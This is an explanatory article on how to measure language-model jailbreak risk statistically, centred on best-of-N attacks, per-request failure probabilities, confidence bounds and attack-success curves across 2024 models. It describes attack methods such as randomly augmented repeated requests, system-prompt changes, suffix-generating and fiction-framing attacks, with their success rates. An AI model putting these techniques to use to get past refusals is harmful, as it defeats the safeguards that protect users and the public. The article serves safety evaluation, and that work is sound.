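# Counting language-model faults when failure is a matter of probability: best-of-N attacks and success curves

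## What it means for a language model to fail with a probability

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible continuation is, picking one and adding it to the text. Developers train the chatbots built on such models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and testers check the training by sending such requests and judging the answers. A model may refuse the same request many times and then comply, so whether a tester finds a flaw depends partly on how many times the tester tries.

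An attacker can exploit this with a best-of-N attack, making up to N attempts at one harmful request and needing only one success. Each attempt usually uses a fresh augmentation, a small random change to the wording or form that leaves the meaning readable. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that the share of requests that succeed at least once keeps rising with the number of attempts. Since the early 1970s, software engineers have had statistical methods for estimating how many flaws a program contains, but it is not obvious that a count is the right measure when a flaw appears only some of the time.

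### How a model draws its answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a model that has read "So long and thanks for" and has a vocabulary of four words. It assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program then chooses a word at random according to these probabilities, a process called sampling, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to rolling a die. The program adds the chosen word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

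A setting called temperature controls how much the die favours the likely words. The model first produces a raw score u for each token. The program divides every score by the temperature τ and converts the results into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

At τ = 1, the probabilities are the ones above. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10, the four words are almost equally likely. In the limit as τ approaches 0, sampling always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

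A refusal is text like any other, so it comes out of the same draws. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the first few tokens of an answer open a refusal 97% of the time and open something else the other 3%. The model computes every later token on the basis of the ones already drawn, so an unusual opening can lead into a quite different answer. Send the request again and the program rolls again. (The fork can also come later in the answer, but the principle is the same.)

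Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often language models respond differently to the same harmful prompt. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds, which set the random choices made in sampling. Another language model labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts drew more than one label over the twenty runs. Across the five runs at a single temperature, labels changed for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0. Some changes were only between refusal and partial answer. When Larsen merged those two labels, the overall share of prompts with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so about one prompt in nine moved in or out of full compliance. Larsen didn't test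 larger models, which may be more or less consistent.

Greedy decoding removes the variation in theory, but not in practice. At temperature 0, Larsen received five identical responses for 73.4% of prompts from Llama 3.1 8B and for only 17.6% from Qwen 2.5 7B. He suspects the cause is small rounding differences in graphics processors that handle many requests in one batch. The labelling model also added some noise, since it occasionally gave different labels to identical text. Anthropic warns in its documentation for programmers that results from its Claude models are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0.

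With many current models, a tester can measure the chance of a bad answer but cannot remove the randomness, because the temperature setting is restricted. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the setting whenever a model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra offers no way to turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic also rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

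### Failures and faults

Software reliability researchers distinguish failures from faults. In *Software Reliability Theory*, Lyu (2002) says a failure occurs when a user perceives that a program has stopped delivering the expected service. A fault, or bug, is the cause of a failure. Suppose a payroll program miscalculates overtime for any shift that crosses midnight at the end of a month. The fault is the incorrect line of code, which can produce thousands of failures, one for each wrong payslip.

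The same distinction between failures and faults applies to language models. A failure is a single output that a judge, either a person or a program, decides the model should not have produced. A fault is the flaw that causes failures and that a repair would remove.

Lyu also treats ordinary software failure as random, but for a different reason. Nobody can predict where the programmers made their mistakes or which input will arrive next. Lyu calls the set of operations a program can execute, together with their probabilities, its operational profile. Given the same month-end shift, though, the payroll program gets the overtime wrong every time. There are exceptions, such as timing faults in distributed systems, which Lyu mentions as hard to verify.

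Statisticians designed fault-counting models for software of this kind. *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model* (Barendregt and van Pul, 1995) describes how testers feed a program random inputs chosen to resemble ordinary use. When the program fails, debuggers find and fix the fault, and testing resumes. The model assumes that the program started with a fixed, unknown number of faults, that each one disappears as soon as it has caused a failure, and that repairs introduce no new ones. If failures come quickly at first and then become less frequent, few faults probably remain, and a statistician can estimate the original total from the times of the failures. In the oldest well-known version, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, every fault contributes equally to the failure rate. Littlewood's 1980 version lets the faults differ, on the grounds that larger ones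 will cause failures earlier.

In both versions a fault is either present in the program or absent, and chance affects only how long testing takes to find it. This is a sensible simplification when one failure is enough for a debugger to find the bad line, and when rerunning the same input will show whether the repair worked. With a language model, rerunning the input is much weaker evidence. If a tester resends the offending request after a repair and the model refuses, the repair may have removed the flaw, or the model may have happened to sample a refusal this time.

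*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single refusal can mislead. The researchers gave 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to a small open model, Llama 2-7B, and used a judge model to score how specific and convincing the answers were. The judge found no failures when each request was tried once, but at least one failure for half of the requests when each was tried 100 times. The researchers suggest that safety training may amount to "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion" of harmful behaviour. They are right to call this a hypothesis, because the result depends on the judge. A cruder judge, which counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, put the share of requests with at least one failure at 100%, partly because some of the answers were incoherent. One author read the answers informally and put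 it at about 42%.

### From one attempt to a curve

An attempt is one request sent to the model and one answer judged. The per-attempt failure probability, written p, is the chance that a single attempt at a given harmful request succeeds, under a stated way of making attempts. The way must be stated because p may change with the temperature, the augmentations or the judge, even if the model stays the same. When augmentations are used, p averages over both the random change to the request and the random draw of the answer.

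The attack success rate at N attempts, ASR@N, is the share of test requests that the attacker breaks at least once within N attempts. A request that yields one failure and 99 refusals counts as broken at N = 100, just as it would with 100 failures. Plotting ASR@N against N gives the success curve, which never falls as N increases.

Researchers often report an attack success rate without clearly stating N, which makes comparisons misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a published comparison of two attacks on the same model, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The first attack had 392 attempts per request and the second had only one. With a p of only 1%, an attack has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the difference in scores may reflect little more than the number of attempts.

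The arithmetic behind that figure is short. A single attempt leaves the request unbroken with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another, the probability that the request withstands all N of them is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The request breaks in every other case. So for one request:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

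Nguyen and colleagues work through an example in which every attempt has the same 1% chance of success (p = 1%). The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 60% by the 90th.

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when each one starts a new conversation and the attacker learns nothing from the previous one, but not when the attacker adapts to each refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, argues that near-duplicate requests, independently drawn augmentations and adaptive attacks produce different curves, so a curve depends on the model, the judge and how the attempts are made.

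Some requests in a test set are harder to break than others. The usual approach is to give each request its own hidden value of p and to treat attempts as independent given that value. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sets it out in a study of randomness in jailbreaks (attacks that get round a model's refusals). Under this approach, the expected ASR@N for the whole set is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the requests. Averaging the p's first and applying the formula once usually gives a much higher number.

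### Two models with the same score

A tester gives two hypothetical models the same 100 harmful requests. Model A always fails on 20 of them and never fails on the other 80. Model B has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, A's failure rate is exactly 20%, and B's is typically within about four points of 20%. If the tester stopped there, they would report that the two models were equally safe.

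| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% |
| 20 | 20% | 99% |

B's figure at ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A's stays at 20%, because further attempts only break the same 20 requests again. A second pass through the test set would be enough to show the difference, because the two lists of broken requests would be identical for A but would have only about four requests in common for B.

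Real systems show both patterns. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 models at 49 settings of the sampling procedure, using 100 harmful prompts and generating 49 answers per prompt at each setting. On average, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered p for many prompts but raised it slightly above zero for others, which was enough to produce a success within 49 attempts. Raising the temperature therefore moved a model some way from A towards B without much changing its one-attempt score.

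Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, look closer to A in *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of their safety. Attacks compromised 46.0% of the tested combinations of task, model and supporting software on one run, and 55.0% at least once in four runs. If every combination had a p of 46%, four runs would have compromised about 91% of them. Most combinations must therefore have had a p near zero or near one. Four runs are too few to estimate p more precisely, since a combination with a p of 10% would avoid compromise in all four about two times in three.

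For model A, a count is enough. There are 20 breakable requests, one pass finds them all, and another pass after a repair shows whether any are left. For model B, the same procedure gives about 20 after one attempt per request, 89 after ten and practically 100 after thirty, so the count depends on how many attempts the tester makes. Taking B's true count to be 100, the number that testing eventually reaches, would not distinguish it from a model with a p of 0.02% on every request. That model would also have a true count of 100, but ten attempts at each request would be expected to break only 0.2% of them. A breakable request is also not the same thing as a fault. All of B's failures might come from one general weakness in its tendency to refuse, which a single round of retraining would remove, and in that case B has only one fault. Littlewood's idea of giving each fault its own rate might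 make the count usable, if the list of faults can include entries such as "this fault causes a failure one time in five". It remains to be settled whether a count repaired in that way can describe model B, or whether the success curve has to replace it.

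## Recording repeated attempts and estimating how often each request fails

To report a fault count, a success curve or both, a tester needs to record the number of attempts, n, and the number of failures among them, k, for each harmful request. Dividing k by n gives an estimate of p, the per-attempt failure probability. This estimate can be badly wrong if the tester counts one random draw several times or stops each run as soon as the model fails.

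### Fixing the conditions

Because p depends on how the attempts are made as well as on the model, the tester should settle the method before starting. This includes the requests, the augmentations, the temperature (or a note that the provider sets it), the maximum answer length, the judge and the system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message. With their ordinary set-up, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on only 5% of their requests to Cygnet, a specially hardened model from the company Gray Swan. After they changed the system prompt, they succeeded on 67%.

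The log should have one row per attempt, with the exact input, the answer, the verdict and the time. Saving only an augmentation's settings is not enough to reproduce the input exactly. When Hughes and colleagues applied the same settings to spoken requests a second time, the new files sounded identical but differed slightly in more than half of their samples. When sent repeatedly, the new files produced failures 9.7% of the time, compared with 14.6% for the originals. Part of that gap may be luck, since the researchers had picked the originals for having already worked once. Saving the answers also lets a tester apply a better judge later without resending the requests.

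The log should record which version of a commercial model answered each request. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on randomness in language models, notes that OpenAI warns developers that answers to identical requests may change slightly over time, and provides a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help track such changes. A sensible order is to try every request once, then every request a second time, and so on, so that if the provider changes something halfway through, the change affects all the requests and not just the last few.

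### The design of the best-of-N study

Hughes and colleagues first posted their study in December 2024 and published it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They sent leading models of 2024 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. They tried each written request up to 10,000 times at temperature 1, making new random changes to the letters each time. They ran similar tests with pictures and audio recordings of the requests, usually with a limit of 7,200 attempts per request.

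GPT-4o judged each answer, and the program stopped working on a request as soon as it found a failure. To avoid stopping on false alarms, the researchers had the program ignore answers of 50 words or fewer and answers that mostly repeated the request. They then read every flagged output themselves and counted it as a failure if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete.

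This design saves money because the program makes few attempts on easy requests. But for each request, it records only which attempt first succeeded, or that every attempt up to the limit failed.

### Where the randomness comes from

A request's failure probability, p, depends on two random draws, the augmentation and the model's answer. If p_a is the failure probability of one augmented version, a, then p is the average of p_a over all the versions the program might draw. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured the two sources of randomness separately on two small open models by drawing 100 augmentations for each of 400 harmful requests and sampling 300 answers to each augmented version. With only one answer per augmentation, a tester can estimate p but can't tell whether all the augmented versions are slightly risky or a few are very risky.

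The hardware also adds some noise, which probably explains why Larsen received varying answers at temperature 0. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), fast serving software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch of requests it is handling. Rounding can then change the last digit, and with it which token is chosen when two have almost the same score. Rounding alone does not explain the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, and that users see different answers because their requests are processed in different batches.

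Besides batching, reused calculations can also make repeated runs differ. Servers often keep their calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests of this practice on 80 multi-step tasks, at temperature 0 and with one request at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token. With reuse on, and one popular program at its default settings, 20.0 to 28.7% of the tasks came out differently on a second run of a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the order of the tasks. The differences disappeared when the researchers restored the stored calculations to the same state. Repeated runs are therefore not independent samples of this variation, and a hundred repeats in quick succession may all reflect the same state of the server.

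Hardware noise persists at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it noticeably shifts token probabilities that are between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those near 0 or 1. It is probably a minor factor in best-of-N attacks. Hughes and colleagues thought it contributed little at temperature 0 compared with the augmentations.

### How much augmentation and temperature matter

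To measure how much the augmentations helped, Hughes and colleagues also sent each written request 500 times unchanged at temperature 1. With augmentations, 500 attempts succeeded on about 66% of the requests for GPT-4o, 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 23% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without them, the rates were about 19%, 3% and 7%, respectively. These figures come from the paper's cost table, and the main text appears to swap GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, resending unchanged requests barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

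The researchers then kept the augmentations and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0. After 10,000 attempts per written request, the share of requests broken was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus, but 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For some models, random changes to the request provide nearly all the variety an attacker needs. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore does not remove the risk, and a low failure rate on unchanged requests is weak evidence about p under augmentation.

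Hughes and colleagues also took the augmented prompts that had succeeded and sent each one another 100 times. These are the average shares of repeats that produced a failure, for written requests:

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
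| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

These figures are safer to cite than an overall average, because the paper gives the average at temperature 1 as roughly 20% in one place, 30% in another and 32% in a caption. The six figures in the table average 28.6%.

On every model, a prompt that had worked once failed at least half the time when tried again at temperature 1. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever. Some had plausibly succeeded at first because of the augmentation, and others because of chance in sampling the answer.

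These rates are not estimates of p, because the researchers sent again only prompts that had already succeeded. Suppose that 99% of the augmented versions of a request cause a failure 0.1% of the time and the other 1% do so 30% of the time. Then p is about 0.4%. But three-quarters of all failures come from that 1%, so a prompt that has succeeded once will succeed again about 23% of the time on average. Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sent successful recordings to Gemini 1.5 Flash another 200 times each. The average success rate was 15%, but the median was only about 2%.

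### Estimating p from the counts

Suppose a tester decides in advance to make n independent attempts at one request and sees k failures. The best simple estimate of p is k/n. An exact 95% interval, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval, has these limits:

- The lower limit is the value of p at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%.
- The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%.

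Three failures in 100 attempts give an estimate of 3% and an interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. Thirty failures in 1,000 attempts give the same estimate, with an interval from 2.0% to 4.3%. The common shortcut of taking two standard errors on either side of the estimate works badly for rare failures. For three failures in 100, its lower limit is negative. For zero failures in 100, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is certain to be zero.

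When there are no failures, only an upper bound is of interest. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n clean attempts in a row would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 29,956 | 0.010% |

Twenty refusals in a row are compatible with a model that fails one time in eight. Statistical software may give an upper bound of 16.8% on the failure rate for the same data, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper tail, so testers should state which bound they used.

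Showing that p is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and even a model that meets this standard may not pass. If its true p is 1 in 20,000, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 attempts.

Testing many requests a few times each can bound the average p tightly while leaving the p of any single request uncertain. Twenty clean attempts at each of 159 requests make 3,180 clean attempts, enough to bound the average p at about 0.09%. But one request could still have a p of nearly 14% if the others were all at zero. Also, if a tester states a separate bound for each request at 95% confidence, about eight of the 159 could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all the bounds at once, the tester can divide the 5% by 159, which raises the bound after n clean attempts from about 3/n to about 8/n. For 20 clean attempts, the exact bound becomes 33%.

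All these intervals are valid only if the judge is right, and judges can disagree widely. When Biroli had two judge models label the same answers, Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as unsafe and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. In a blind audit of 500 answers, humans confirmed only 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. They also found harm in about 3% of the answers that both judges had passed. Since the judges passed most answers, they may have missed more failures than they caught.

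False alarms matter most when p is very small. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, it will almost certainly flag at least one refusal in 10,000 attempts, so a request the model always refuses will count as broken. In the study by Hughes and colleagues, people reviewed the flagged answers, which guards against this, but nobody read the answers the judge passed.

### Repeats that are not separate attempts

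The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws. If a tester sends the same prompt 500 times at temperature 0 and gets the same refusal every time, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, but the tester has learned little more than they would have from sending the prompt once.

The same mistake is harder to spot when the answers do vary. Suppose a tester draws N augmentations and samples M answers to each. If the tester's estimate of p is the share of all N × M answers that are failures, its variance is:

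Var(p_a) / N + average of p_a(1 − p_a) / (N × M)

Sampling more answers per augmentation shrinks only the second term. For the earlier request, 1% of augmented versions are vulnerable and p is 0.4%. With 1,000 fresh augmentations and one answer each, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points. With 10 augmentations and 100 answers each, it is almost 1 point, because the 10 will usually include no vulnerable version. The second design gives only about as much precision as 43 independent attempts, so a tester who treats its 1,000 answers as independent will report an interval that is far too narrow.

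Repeats are also less likely to produce a failure. Biroli shows that M answers to one augmentation are never more likely to include a failure than one answer to each of M fresh augmentations. In the same example, the chance of at least one failure is 10% with 100 answers to one augmentation and 33% with one answer to each of 100 fresh augmentations.

The simplest remedy is to draw a new augmentation for every attempt. If a tester already has several answers per augmentation, they can treat each augmentation, rather than each answer, as one data point by computing its failure rate and basing the interval on how those rates vary. This method needs a reasonable number of augmentations, and it still won't help if none of the versions the model is vulnerable to was drawn.

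### Stopping at the first success

When a program stops at the first failure, every broken request has k = 1, and n is whatever attempt the failure came on. Call that attempt T. The estimate k/n becomes 1/T, which is too high on average. A request with a p of 1% has almost a 10% chance of breaking within its first ten attempts, and every such run gives an estimate of 10% or more. Averaged over all possible runs, the estimate is:

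average of 1/T = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

When p is 1%, the estimate 1/T averages 4.7%. When p is 0.1%, it averages 0.69%, nearly seven times the true value. Hughes and colleagues used 1/T as each broken request's probability in an appendix on improving their forecasts, so those probabilities are biased upward.

Stopping at the first failure also gives an imprecise estimate of p. If a request first produces a failure on attempt 100, the exact 95% interval for p runs from 0.025% to 3.7%, a range of more than a hundredfold. A tester can do better by continuing to the r-th failure, with r at least 2. The estimate (r − 1)/(T − 1) is then correct on average, where T is now the attempt on which the r-th failure came.

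A request that never fails in 10,000 attempts may still have a small chance of failing, since the upper bound on p is 0.03%. In their main analysis, Hughes and colleagues treated such requests as having no chance of failing, and they acknowledge that this makes their estimates for larger numbers of attempts too low. Leaving out requests that rarely or never fail makes estimates too high. For Llama 3.1 8B, Biroli compared an analysis of all 100 requests with one that left out 20 that could not be fitted individually, many of which had produced few or no failures. Leaving them out raised the estimated p of a typical request from about 6% to about 13%.

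Human review can create another kind of unbroken request. Suppose the judge flags an answer on attempt 40, the program stops, and a reviewer later decides the answer was harmless. The request has survived 40 attempts, not 10,000, and the upper bound on its p is 7.2%. Hughes and colleagues found that such cases made some of their results level off at high numbers of attempts, which wrongly suggested that the attack had reached a limit. The program should have resumed attempts on those requests.

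A tester can still use data of this kind if the calculation accounts for the stopping rule. The probability that a request first breaks on attempt T is p(1 − p)^(T − 1), and the probability that it survives n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The tester can combine these terms across requests to estimate the distribution of p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the data from Hughes and colleagues and suggested a similar correction, adjusted for the limit of 10,000 attempts. They also noted that the original program made its attempts in batches of 60, so the attempts may not have been fully independent.

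In a new test, it is easier to avoid the problem by making a fixed number of attempts at every request, say 100, without stopping at a failure. Then k/n and the exact interval apply directly. If there is money left, the tester can keep trying the requests that have not yet failed until each one fails or reaches a higher limit, and the log should mark where this second stage began.

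## Drawing the curve of success against attempts

The log now has the number of attempts and failures for each request. The simplest way to draw a success curve is to count, for each N, the share of requests with at least one failure in their first N attempts. This estimate is correct on average, but it depends on the order in which the failures happened to occur. A request whose failures came on attempts 40, 41 and 90 counts as having no failures until attempt 40, though they could just as easily have come on attempts 2, 60 and 75. Averaging over all possible orders of the same attempts gives a steadier curve.

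### From counts to a curve

Suppose a tester has stored M attempts at a request and k of them were failures. If the tester picks N of the M at random, the chance that at least one is a failure is:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M, and C(M − k, N) is the number of those choices that contain no failures. Averaging the formula's value over all requests gives the estimate of ASR@N. A request with three failures in 100 stored attempts contributes 3% at N = 1, 27% at N = 10 and 88% at N = 50.

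The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where it estimates how often a model writes at least one working program in a given number of tries. It is correct on average because any set of N independent attempts has probability (1 − p)^N of containing no failures, and averaging over many such sets does not change that.

Putting k/M in place of p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives an estimate that is too low on average. For a request with a p of 1% and 100 stored attempts, the true ASR@100 is 63%, but the estimate averages 47%. In more than a third of such runs, the model never fails and the estimate is zero. Runs with more failures than expected can't make up the difference, because no estimate can exceed 100%. According to the 2021 paper, the gap does not fully close even when the tester has stored more than five times N attempts.

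Programs should avoid calculating the two counts directly, since C(10,000, 5,000) has about 3,000 digits. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of chip-design tasks, includes code for an equivalent product of k ordinary numbers:

1 − (1 − N/(M − k + 1)) × (1 − N/(M − k + 2)) × … × (1 − N/M)

If M − k is smaller than N, the answer is simply 1.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that the formula needs M to be at least N, so it cannot extend the curve beyond the stored attempts. It is also imprecise when N is close to M. For a single request with a p of 1%, the estimate of ASR@100 has a standard deviation of 48 percentage points with 100 stored attempts and about 12 points with 1,000. Averaging over many requests reduces both standard deviations.

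If a test makes 100 attempts at every request and then more at the unbroken ones, the tester needs both methods. Up to N = 100, the tester applies the formula to the first 100 attempts at each request. Beyond that, the tester calculates the share of requests that broke by attempt N. The two parts of the curve meet at N = 100, where the formula gives each request 1 if it broke and 0 if it didn't.

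When a program always stops at the first failure, as in the study by Hughes and colleagues, simple counting is the right method at every N. They instead shuffled each request's recorded attempts 100 times and averaged the resulting curves. If a request first broke on attempt T, then for any N smaller than T, a fraction N/T of the shuffles put its only failure among the first N attempts and count it as broken too early. A request that did break by attempt N still counts as broken in every shuffle. Shuffling can therefore only raise the curve, except at the right-hand end, where it changes nothing.

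The size of the error depends on how many attempts each request took to first succeed. Hughes and colleagues found that first successes were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of attempts. With that pattern and a final attack success rate of 78%, shuffling would add about 8 percentage points to the estimate at 100 attempts.

### The curves for 2024 models

When Hughes and colleagues sent each request once without augmentations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 0.6% of them, or one request in 159. With augmentations, its ASR was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%. These are the results for written requests on six models of that year:

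| Model | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5% | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.9% | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.4% | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.7% | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

The shuffling probably makes the figures for fewer than 10,000 attempts a few points too high. Even so, no curve had levelled off by 1,000 attempts, and a test that stopped at 100 would have missed more than three-quarters of the requests that eventually succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

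Hughes and colleagues fitted each curve with a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

The graph of −log(ASR) against N is then a straight line on logarithmic axes. The constant a sets its height and b sets how steeply it falls. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the unbroken share, so under the formula the unbroken share falls roughly as a power of N. The two differ at lower success rates. At an ASR of 10%, for example, the unbroken share is 0.9 but −log(ASR), using natural logarithms, is 2.3.

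The table allows a check of the fit. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) falls from 0.887 at 100 attempts to 0.249 at 10,000, so b is about 0.28. A straight line between those two points implies an ASR of 62.5% at 1,000 attempts, close to the measured 62.7%.

The slopes are only loosely similar across models, although Hughes and colleagues describe them as consistent for many models and the heights as very different. The same two-point calculation gives a b of 0.25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.47 for GPT-4o mini, so making ten times as many attempts reduces −log(ASR) by 44% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 66% for GPT-4o mini. Feng and colleagues say that the slope varies substantially across combinations of attack, model and judge. Some curves are not straight. Schaeffer and colleagues note that for Llama 3 8B, −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law.

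Hughes and colleagues fitted the line using values of N evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that the many points at large N would not dominate, and ignored the first five points. Ordinary regression software gives unreliable standard errors for this method because it treats neighbouring points on the success curve as independent, when they come from mostly the same attempts.

### Error bars

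The right error bars depend on which requests the tester wants to draw conclusions about. If those are only the 159 requests in the test, the uncertainty comes from chance variation in the attempts. Hughes and colleagues used the standard deviation across their 100 shuffles, which captures at most part of that variation. At 10,000 attempts every shuffle gives the same ASR, so the error bar is zero, even though a fresh run would not succeed on exactly the same requests.

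A tester usually wants to know about other requests of the same kind, and the standard way to calculate an interval for them is the bootstrap. The tester draws 159 requests at random from the 159, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the curve. After 1,000 or more draws, the middle 95% of the values at each N form the interval. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use long-term memories, resamples whole prompts because several answers to one prompt are not independent. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, does the same for attack success. Each resampled request keeps its own attempts, so the interval reflects chance in both the attempts and the choice of requests. The tester can also refit the power law to every resampled curve to get an interval for b that reflects both.

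For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 78% at 10,000 attempts, this method gives an interval of roughly 72% to 84%. Many more attempts at the same requests would hardly narrow it. The tester would need more requests, and they would have to resemble the ones of interest, because HarmBench is not a random sample of the harmful requests people might make.

When comparing two models, the tester should use the same resampled requests for both and calculate the difference between the curves. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard to break on one model tended to be hard on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Pairing the requests removes much of this shared variation, so the interval for the difference is usually narrower than the two separate intervals suggest.

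Intervals from a bootstrap over requests still leave out some errors. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of safety training that uses such intervals, says they do not capture wrong verdicts by the judge or variation between training runs, among other things.

### Curves that cross

The hypothetical models A and B had the same score at one attempt, and their scores diverged with more attempts. Curves can also cross. If B's p were 10% on every request instead of 20%, B would start at half of A's score and overtake A on the third attempt, when B's expected ASR would be 27% and A's would still be 20%.

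Feng and colleagues found a real example with two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. One attack made random changes to the letters, like the attack used by Hughes and colleagues. The other, ADV-LLM, used a language model trained to write extra text that makes a refusal less likely. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, ADV-LLM was the stronger attack at one attempt, but the letter changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. By 1,000 attempts, the letter changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

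The researchers' fitted distributions imply an average p of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the letter changes. ADV-LLM succeeded often on some requests and almost never on others, so repeating it helped less. A developer who ranked the two attacks at N = 1 would concentrate on the wrong one if real attackers made hundreds of attempts. The ranking also depends on the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, ADV-LLM had succeeded on every request by 1,000 attempts, while the letter changes had succeeded on 98%. ADV-LLM's creators had trained it on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of that target.

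Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, an attack that presents the request as fiction scored 32% with one answer per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers. When the researchers allowed both attacks five answers, the fiction attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. But they also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of answers may explain only part of the reversal.

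Attacks that rewrite a request in response to refusals need a different horizontal axis. Each step builds on the ones before it, so a random sample of N steps would not be an attack anyone could carry out. *Cortex* treats a whole adaptive sequence, with its own fixed budget, as a single attempt. A tester can then run many independent sequences and use the same formula, where N is the number of sequences instead of the number of answers.

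### How judge errors grow

On Llama 3.1 8B, the letter changes succeeded on 98% of requests within 1,000 attempts according to HarmBench's classifier, but on only 88% when GPT-4.1 mini was the judge. Repeated attempts can widen such disagreements, because each attempt adds another response that a judge could misclassify.

If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N:

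| False-alarm rate (f) | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
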